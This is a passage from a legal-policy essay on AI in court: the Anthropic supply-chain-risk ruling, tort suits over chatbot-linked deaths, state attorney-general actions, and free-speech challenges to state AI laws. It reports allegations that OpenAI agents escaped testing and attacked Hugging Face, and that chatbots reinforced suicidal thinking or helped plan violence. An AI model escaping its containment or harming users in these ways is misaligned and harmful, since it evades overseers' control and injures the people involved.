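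The government's supporters also argue that judges know too little about military needs to manage purchasing in wartime. This is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker in this case. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials all filed briefs for Anthropic. They do not see the Department's current plans and are not responsible for them, but their briefs show that people with military experience disagreed about the risk. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) also reported that the government's own lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque." If the Department cannot see inside a model either, its prediction of how the model will behave depends less on special expertise.

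### What Section 4713 allows

Section 4713 lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and related subcontracts to reduce a "supply chain risk." Congress defined this as the possibility that "any person" could sabotage an information technology product, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it, at any stage from design to retirement. The purpose must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it.

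Before excluding a supplier, the agency head must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Normally he must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before deciding. If an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, he may delay the notice, but he must give it as soon as practicable afterward.

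Secretary Pete Hegseth used the urgent route. He signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it by email the next day. On March 6 the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

### The April order and the May argument

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay on March 11, offering evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed to a contradiction in the Department's position, which required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months but barred other contractors from using it on Department work.

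On April 8 the court refused to block the designation for now, because it considered the danger of judges managing wartime procurement greater than Anthropic's "relatively contained risk of financial harm." Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that the military was then using AI tools in its conflict with Iran, and that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness." But the panel had not ruled that the designation was lawful. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the panel left open both what counts as a supply chain risk and what is urgent enough to justify a shortened procedure. The panel agreed to hear the case quickly.

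The Department's own timetable makes the balance look less one-sided. The Department planned to keep using Claude for months, so a stay lasting until the summer would have changed little inside its own systems. The main effect would have been to let contractors keep using Claude for Department work.

At the argument on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas said that even setting aside the officials' heated language and the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, the Department would still have a concern because "the model is unpredictable." Axios noted that this is true of AI models in general. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, both appointed by President Trump, doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, appointed by President George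 H. W. Bush, had been on the panel that refused the stay, and the docket records no disagreement from her. At the argument, she called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach," according to Whitford's *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* (2026).

The judges then asked for more briefs. On June 3, while the parties were writing them, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the exclusion. The court combined Anthropic's second petition with the first and accepted further briefs until August 3. Judge Henderson would not have allowed this last round of briefs.

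### Whether "manipulate" requires a bad motive

On September 25 the panel rejected both petitions by two votes to one, with Judge Katsas writing for himself and Judge Rao. They first had to decide whether a supplier that openly restricts its own product can be a supply chain risk.

The majority rejected Anthropic's argument that Congress wrote Section 4713 to stop hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA, it took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow." Neither meaning includes a motive. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this passage and much of the later reasoning.

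Judge Henderson interpreted the same words by looking at the terms around them. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe hostile acts, so she concluded that "otherwise manipulate," at the end of the list, covers only acts of the same type, meaning intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She wrote that Congress had not aimed the statute at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition. This must be a mistake, since the passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from her dissent all support the opposite conclusion.

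The wording gives both readings some support. Congress wrote "any person," not "any adversary." It attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and a person can extract data without malice. But if every skillful change that denies a function already counts as manipulation, "maliciously" seems unnecessary, because a harmful function added innocently would count too.

Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. He concedes that such legislative history cannot settle a case. Judge Henderson also used legislative history.

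The case for deference does not help much on this question, because officials can use military experience to judge how dangerous a supplier is but not to determine what Congress meant by "manipulate." The majority said it owed the Department more deference on national security assessments, but it interpreted the definition itself, as courts have had to do since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on ambiguous statutes.

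### Control through the next version

Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Department cannot keep using an old version forever.

The majority supported this with facts about how Anthropic builds its models. The D.C. Circuit's opinion describes how the company has blocked Claude from helping make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a constitution, a document of general principles that, according to chief science officer Jared Kaplan, include weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. The majority added that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

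It also relied on the episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding. The majority held that the dispute left the Department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

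Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits in dispute, so these facts do not directly connect to them. The majority could still rely on the facts because Section 4713 requires only a risk, and a company that objects to a use and trains every new version of its model could train its objection into the next one.

Judge Henderson thought the majority's reading was too broad. Under it, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Anthropic separately objects that the Department's stated fear shifted during the litigation from interference with deployed models to changes in new ones, an objection Judge Lin had accepted.

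### A clean break instead of a narrower measure

The Department had narrower options. It could have ended its own contract with Anthropic, or kept Claude out of weapons and surveillance systems while letting contractors use it to draft documents. Hegseth still had to find that such measures were not reasonably available.

The majority held that once he had identified the risk, he could choose "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. This is the executive's most practical argument. The Department has many contractors, and they often change how they use AI tools. Checking each use would take staff and months of work, and a contractor could still make a mistake.

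But this reasoning would justify a complete ban in almost any case, because examining individual uses always takes longer than banning them all. Congress required the agency head to consider less intrusive measures, and that requirement does little if inconvenience is enough to rule them out. Judge Henderson did not address this point. CCIA reports that her dissent focused entirely on the definition, and on her reading there was no covered risk to reduce.

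### Notice after the exclusion

Anthropic argued that no real urgency justified Hegseth's decision to skip advance notice. The majority held that any mistake was harmless. The Department had sent a fuller notice with its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. It rejected the due process claim for similar reasons, concluding that the need to move quickly allowed the Department to hear the company after the exclusion instead of before.

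The refusal that helped make the error harmless came on June 3, two weeks after the oral argument. By then Hegseth had publicly committed himself to the decision, and his lawyers had defended it in two courts. A person in that position is less likely to change his mind than one who has not yet decided, which is the reason for requiring advance notice. If a later refusal always makes the error harmless, an agency can skip the notice whenever it expects to reject the supplier's objections.

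The claim of urgency also fits poorly with the 180-day phase-out. The phase-out does not show that officials were insincere, because replacing an AI model takes time even when the danger is real. But the Department could have heard Anthropic's reply during those months without keeping Claude in its systems any longer than planned. In a joint brief, TechNet (2026) and three other trade associations, including CCIA, went further and argued that the Department had in effect debarred Anthropic (shut it out of contracting) without the required procedure.

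### A refused term or protected speech

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech. But it found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for supporting "greater governmental regulation of AI technology."

Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the parallel designation, partly because the two courts considered different speech. The D.C. Circuit majority asked whether officials were punishing Anthropic for its views on regulation, and found little connection between their actions and those views. Judge Lin asked whether they were punishing the company for publicly explaining its two limits. The company's refusal and its explanation were part of the same dispute, so it is hard to say that the Department reacted only to the refusal.

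Hegseth's February deadline fits the majority's account, but his public attack on the company's "defective altruism" fits it less well, because a contracting officer who only wanted a different contract clause would have had no reason to mention the company's philosophy.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked on October 13 for a rehearing by the panel or by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments in the petition:

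- The majority's definition gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- Hegseth invoked urgency "in a single conclusory sentence," and the majority was wrong to call the missing notice harmless.
- The circuit's own precedents require notice before a national security designation unless the government shows a specific need to skip it. As a result, Anthropic received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations.
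- The majority found no intent to retaliate despite the Department's own words, while the California court found direct evidence of it.

The petition also says that the case raises questions of exceptional importance. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supported the petition, along with other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI and is consistent with Catholic teaching. The government may answer such a petition only if the court asks it to.

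The court had not ruled on the petition by November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case. Section 4713 supports his prediction because it sends all challenges to the D.C. Circuit. No other appeals court can reach a different reading, and the Supreme Court often waits for such a disagreement before it takes a case, so the majority's definition will probably stand for years if the full court declines. The full court could also decide the case on the definition alone, without reaching the harder questions about notice and motive.

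There are also reasons to expect a refusal. Agencies have rarely used Section 4713, so the judges could wait to see whether the reading causes problems. Many judges are also reluctant to overrule colleagues on a military decision, regardless of how they read the statute's grammar.

### What the ruling means for a model trained to refuse

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to select targets without human approval, announces this, and sells the model to the Department. Under the majority's reading, the developer has manipulated the product's design, because training is a way of skillfully arranging it, and has denied a function, because the model declines the task. The developer's motive and openness do not affect whether the definition applies.

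The same reasoning covers refusals that almost everyone wants, since a model that will not help make nerve gas also denies its user a function. Because the leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests, the definition no longer separates dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones. The agency head makes that distinction when deciding that an exclusion is necessary and that no lesser measure would do. Courts defer most on these judgments. In practice, a trained refusal puts a developer at risk when the agency objects to it.

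A developer could try to protect itself by giving the agency a full list, in advance, of the requests its model will refuse. This would work for fixed blocks, but not for a model trained on general principles like the ones in Claude's constitution. Such a model may decline a request that nobody thought to list, and its developer may not be able to predict which one. Officials therefore have good reason to worry about surprises during an operation, whatever Anthropic's intentions.

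Removing the refusals from a government version might not be enough either. Anthropic had already made Claude Gov less restrictive, and the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. The court upheld the exclusion anyway, partly because the next version might behave differently. A developer could accept an "any lawful use" clause, give the Department enough control over training to prevent unexpected behavior, or stay out of defense work. Judge Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

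Developers also have different incentives under the two readings. Under Judge Henderson's, a developer is safer if it discloses its limits, because only a hidden guardrail could count as deception. Under the majority's, disclosure doesn't keep a developer outside the definition, and it gives officials a record to cite. Hiding the limits would still be a poor strategy, because a refusal during an operation would be strong evidence for exclusion. Developers therefore have more reason under the majority's reading to drop their limits than to hide them.

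The ruling reaches beyond the military, because Section 4713 gives its powers to agency heads in general. A civilian department that disliked a model's refusals could try to use the same definition. It would still need a national security reason, and a later panel could point out that the record in this case also contained past refusals, a dispute over a live operation and a breakdown in negotiations. But the panel's reading of "manipulate" did not depend on those facts.

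Supporters of the executive can reply that the developer keeps its freedom outside government work. Section 4713 covers an agency's own contracts and the subcontracts for its work, so Anthropic may still train Claude as it likes and sell it to anyone else, including defense contractors for their civilian business. Contractors may find it hard to keep the two kinds of work separate. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that stops to avoid having to separate its work extends the exclusion beyond what Section 4713 allows the Department to order.

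## The case for liability: suits by injured people make developers more careful

Supporters of liability worry about developers whose safety limits are too loose, whereas the Anthropic cases concerned a developer whose limits were too strict for its customer. They rely mainly on tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury, usually for money. A company that expects to pay for the harm its AI system causes has a reason to prevent it, and no regulator has to work out in advance which precautions the company should take.

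### When lawsuits control a risk better than rules

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that favor either lawsuits or safety rules. A company usually understands its product's risks better than an agency does, so it often makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay if they fail. Lawsuits work less well when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, because it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay for. Companies are also less careful when they expect to escape suit, which is more likely if the harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Finally, lawsuits tend to have lower administrative costs, since people sue only after something has gone wrong, while an agency must pay its inspectors every year.

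The case for liability only partly fits frontier AI. Developers know much more about their models than any agency does, although they can't fully predict them either. Chatbot injuries are unusually easy to trace because the company stores a record of every word the model produced. A cyberattack by an anonymous user, or a slow decline in people's ability to think for themselves, would be much harder to trace to one developer.

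In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using liability and regulation together generally works better than using either alone. Regulators require the wrong precautions because they lack knowledge, and liability leads to the wrong precautions because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay damages.

### How a company's assets limit its caution

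Suppose a precaution costs *C* and lowers the chance of a harm *H* by *d*. Society gains from the precaution if *C* is less than *d × H*. But if a company can pay at most *A*, *H* is more than *A*, and the company would lose a lawsuit over the harm with probability *q*, then it gains only if *C* is less than *d × q × A*.

For example, suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If the developer can pay only $50 billion, its own expected loss is $5 million, even if every victim sues and wins. A $20 million precaution that removed the risk would prevent five times its cost in expected harm, but it would leave the developer's shareholders $15 million worse off on average.

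The gap disappears for any harm below $50 billion, so liability can work well for ordinary accidents, even very expensive ones. Above that amount, the gap grows with the harm. In a catastrophe that killed most people or destroyed the courts, *q* would be close to zero and the threat of a lawsuit would have almost no effect.

### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI, proposes closing this gap with punitive damages. Courts would add them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for and that is linked to an uninsurable risk. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened.

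In the example above, the developer escapes $95 million of the expected loss. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident, in which an AI agent escapes a test and does $10 million of damage to another company. Punitive damages of $9.5 billion for that accident would add the missing $95 million to the developer's expected costs, and the developer could afford them. But if the smaller accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the award would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer could pay. In this example, the smaller accident must be about 19 times as likely as the catastrophe for punitive damages to make up the full $95 million. If no smaller accident happens before the catastrophe, courts have no chance to award these damages.

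Existing law would not allow such awards. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says current law requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The punitive part of the award in the example is 950 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards will satisfy due process if that ratio is ten or more.

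Proving negligence is also hard, because a plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and there is no agreed way to make a frontier model safe. Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development with blasting dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Weil, adds a proposal to require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. This would increase the money available to victims and give insurers a reason to check developers' precautions.

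One serious problem, which Weil concedes, is that developers might work hard to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the catastrophic risk, and so remove the warnings of a catastrophe. He proposes raising punitive damages the more closely the two risks move together. Better containment of test environments would reduce both, while a filter that blocks one embarrassing answer would reduce only the smaller one. This is sensible in principle, but a court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts' estimates of it differ enormously.

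Other critics think Weil gives tort law too large a role. Weil (2024) reports in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until regulators act. He replies that the basic problem with frontier AI is that developers impose risks on other people, and that liability makes them bear the cost. Shavell's conditions support Weil on knowledge and his critics on ability to pay. Weil's remedy for developers' limited ability to pay depends on judges or legislators changing the law, so lawsuits alone cannot bring it about.

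### Garcia and Raine

The suits that have reached court are about harms on a much smaller scale. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She claimed negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and also sued Google, which had hired the app's founders.

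In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in central Florida, let most of the case proceed. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that Garcia's factual allegations were true and decided only whether they would support a legal claim. The case never reached trial. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reported in January 2026 that Google and Character Technologies had agreed to settle suits over injuries to underage users, including two suicides. The companies did not admit wrongdoing, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

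Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT failed to end conversations about suicide and that OpenAI designed it to put user engagement ahead of its own safety protocols. Besides damages, they asked for an order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, refuse requests about methods of self-harm and warn users about psychological dependence. If they win that order, a judge will have limited how OpenAI can deploy a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

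OpenAI's defense concerns causation. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Adam's parents could also cite that number, since it suggests that ChatGPT recognized a crisis many times and kept talking. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reported that the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

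### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must show that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Courts have generally held that the ideas in a book are not a product for this purpose. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim by two people who had become critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A chatbot resembles a book because it produces words, but it also resembles a machine because engineers choose how it behaves.

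Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because training determines both its design and what it says. Mondaq rightly describes the product question as still open, because the settlement ended the case before Conway could revisit it.

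Plaintiffs may not need product liability to apply. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that product liability was a poor fit for social media platforms but let negligence claims against them proceed. A California judge could rule the same way on claims over ChatGPT, although the families would then have to prove carelessness.

The companies' other main argument is the First Amendment. American courts have usually dismissed suits that blame a song or a video game for a death, partly to protect free expression. Character Technologies wanted the same protection for its chatbots. Conway allowed it to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. She left the question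 open, and her ruling does not bind other judges.

The same dispute has now returned to a Florida federal court, where the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that she answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

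### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. But the law does not protect a company that helped create the content.

A chatbot writes its own sentences, so its developer appears to be unprotected. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations. A developer can reply that the model only rearranges what people wrote in its training data, or that it repeated a web page it had found in a search. The second reply is stronger, because in that case another person did provide the information.

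Many plaintiffs avoid the question by suing over the system's design, including its tendency to agree with users and its failure to stop a dangerous conversation. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that Section 230 offers weak protection against such claims. Conway's ruling did not test that argument, because the defendants in Garcia's case relied on the First Amendment instead.

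### The growing group of cases against OpenAI

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI that plaintiffs had filed in different California counties. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused them until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases concern GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Some involve people who died and others involve people who survived. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about methods of self-harm.

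Coordination lets one judge answer the shared legal questions for every case, so a single ruling that ChatGPT is not a product would weaken every family's claim. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported a separate suit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medication.

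Liability is a harder question when a user is violent toward someone else, because the victim never used the product. In August 2025 a former technology worker, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court, and his estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that the federal case would go ahead alongside the state one.

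An anonymous woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 obtained a court order almost immediately. She said that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her and would do so again. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who lends a car or a gun to a person likely to misuse it. OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, Judge Kahn kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs. The order was easy to grant because it affected one account, the danger was specific, and OpenAI had already done most of what she asked for.

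### State attorneys general

A state's attorney general can sue on behalf of the public without having suffered an injury. Early in 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue an AI chatbot company, accusing Character Technologies of exposing children to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. In May, Pennsylvania sued the same company over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a doctor. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Rinkerman (2026) notes that Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation of the company.

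Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the states filed separately using the same outside lawyers. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it had reason to know otherwise. They also object to how the company collects children's data. Oregon filed a child-safety suit on November 17 (Campbell 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). All these suits are at an early stage.

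Deception is easier to prove than wrongful death. Under a typical consumer protection statute, a state must show that the company made misleading claims, but need not prove that ChatGPT caused any particular suicide. The drawback is that a company might satisfy the statute by adding a warning label and making its advertising more modest, without changing the model. Some of the October suits go further. Iowa, for example, brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

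### A defendant that ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes the company as saying that high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" had left it unable to support the business. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses private suits against the company, and people with unpaid injury claims usually join the other unsecured creditors, behind any lenders who hold collateral.

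This is the ability-to-pay problem on a small scale, but high development costs also contributed to the failure, so it does not show that lawsuits alone can close an AI company. The failure also shows how weak a safety measure can be if no court has ordered it. The company had voluntarily restricted children's access to some features, and 40 attorneys general warned in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) that a buyer could reverse those restrictions. By late November, according to Bot Mutiny, 42 attorneys general were asking the court to reject a sale planned for December 1 that would transfer the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts.

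### Harm that has not happened yet

Almost all these plaintiffs are suing over an injury that has already occurred, because a claim for damages requires one. The court needs a particular victim, a chain of events linking the injury to the defendant, and a measurable loss. All three exist in the chatbot death cases, but none exists for a possible future pandemic designed with an AI system.

Liability for harms like suicide can still reduce the risk of catastrophe if the same precautions help with both. A developer that delays a release to test for dangerous conversations might also use the time to test for dangerous biological capabilities. But age checks and crisis-line referrals don't stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Suits over suicides mainly give developers a reason to prevent suicides, which is worthwhile, but they don't make developers much more careful about catastrophes.

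Two suits filed in November 2026 try to go further by asking for court orders instead of compensation. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. He alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of this from Hugging Face and has since admitted losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times.

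California relies partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials sue to stop a condition that endangers the community, such as a leaking factory. A nuisance suit can target a continuing danger before it causes its worst harm. The state also wants civil penalties. Its allegations are still unproven, and a judge will have to decide whether a series of separate security failures amounts to a continuing condition.

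On November 12 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any new AI models, on the grounds that the companies cannot prevent the models from causing catastrophic harm. The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. They therefore allege that advancing AI forced them to divert resources from other work, according to *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026). In a 2023 case brought by the California Medical Association, the California Supreme Court held that a group can sue on this basis if it spent the resources responding to a threat to its existing mission and not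 preparing the lawsuit.

The groups will probably find it easier to get into court than to win. They must connect each company's conduct to a danger serious enough to justify halting all its new models, including harmless ones. California judges may also decline unfair competition claims that would require them to settle complex economic policy. Bonta's request is easier to grant because he can point to attacks that have already happened and ask a judge to change how one company runs its tests.

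## The case against safety laws in court: free speech and federal power

Developers also sue to overturn limits that legislatures have imposed on them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models, sued three states between December 2025 and July 2026, and the US Justice Department supported it in two of the cases. Opponents of the state laws argue that a state may not dictate what an AI model says or force its developer to publish statements the state wants. They also argue that one country should not have fifty sets of rules for the same product. They think courts should settle this because the Constitution limits what a state may do even when its voters support the law.

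### What the companies claim as speech

The First Amendment bars the government from forcing people to speak as well as from silencing them. xAI uses this principle to challenge laws that require developers to publish information. Its argument is strongest when the state requires disclosure on a politically loaded topic. For example, a company that must report on bias in its data will face pressure to change the data, so the state can influence the model without ordering any change to it.

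xAI also claims that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis (2026). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court compared a social network that chooses which posts to show with a newspaper editor. A developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and rewards some answers over others. If a legislature could punish a developer for "biased" answers about policing or immigration, it would have to decide which answers were biased, and a state with opposite politics could demand the opposite answers.

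The free speech argument works better for a chatbot's opinions than for much of what state laws cover. Software that ranks job applicants helps employers make hiring decisions, which the law has long regulated even though employers make them in words. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court noted that a law requiring an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign regulates conduct rather than speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the First Amendment protects decisions that a company hands over to an AI tool. In Garcia's suit over her son's death, Judge Conway left the First Amendment question open.

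### How the level of scrutiny decides a case

Judges don't apply one free speech test to every law. They first classify the speech, and the classification determines how much the state has to prove. A disclosure law can face any of these three tests:

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review (lenient) | Factual, uncontroversial statements that a seller must make about its own goods or services | The duty reasonably relates to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |
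| *Central Hudson* review (intermediate) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech that the government compels or restricts because of its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Courts applied both the lenient test and the strict one to California's AB 587. The law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued. According to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the trial judge treated the reports as factual disclosures and applied *Zauderer*, the lenient test. The state had an easy case under that test because users have an interest in knowing a platform's rules and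 a report on the rules is reasonably related to that interest. The judge did not find the reporting unduly burdensome, and he refused to block the law.

In September 2024 a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel reversed him. AEI's *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024) reports that Judge Milan Smith stressed how intensely people debate these categories. Revision Legal's *9th Circuit* explains that the reports made X describe its editorial policies in the state's terms, which the panel did not consider commercial disclosure. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, so the state had to show that no narrower law would do. The panel readily identified narrower options, such as requiring a company to say whether it moderates a category without having to define it. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the disputed reports.

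Both courts considered the same reporting duty and differed only in the test they applied. Companies therefore try to describe a disclosure as an opinion on a contested subject, while states compare it to an ingredient label.

### California's training-data law

xAI used this approach on December 29, 2025, when it sued over California's AB 2013, three days before the law's first deadline. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI claimed that California was compelling speech and also taking its trade secrets without compensation.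 It argued too that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

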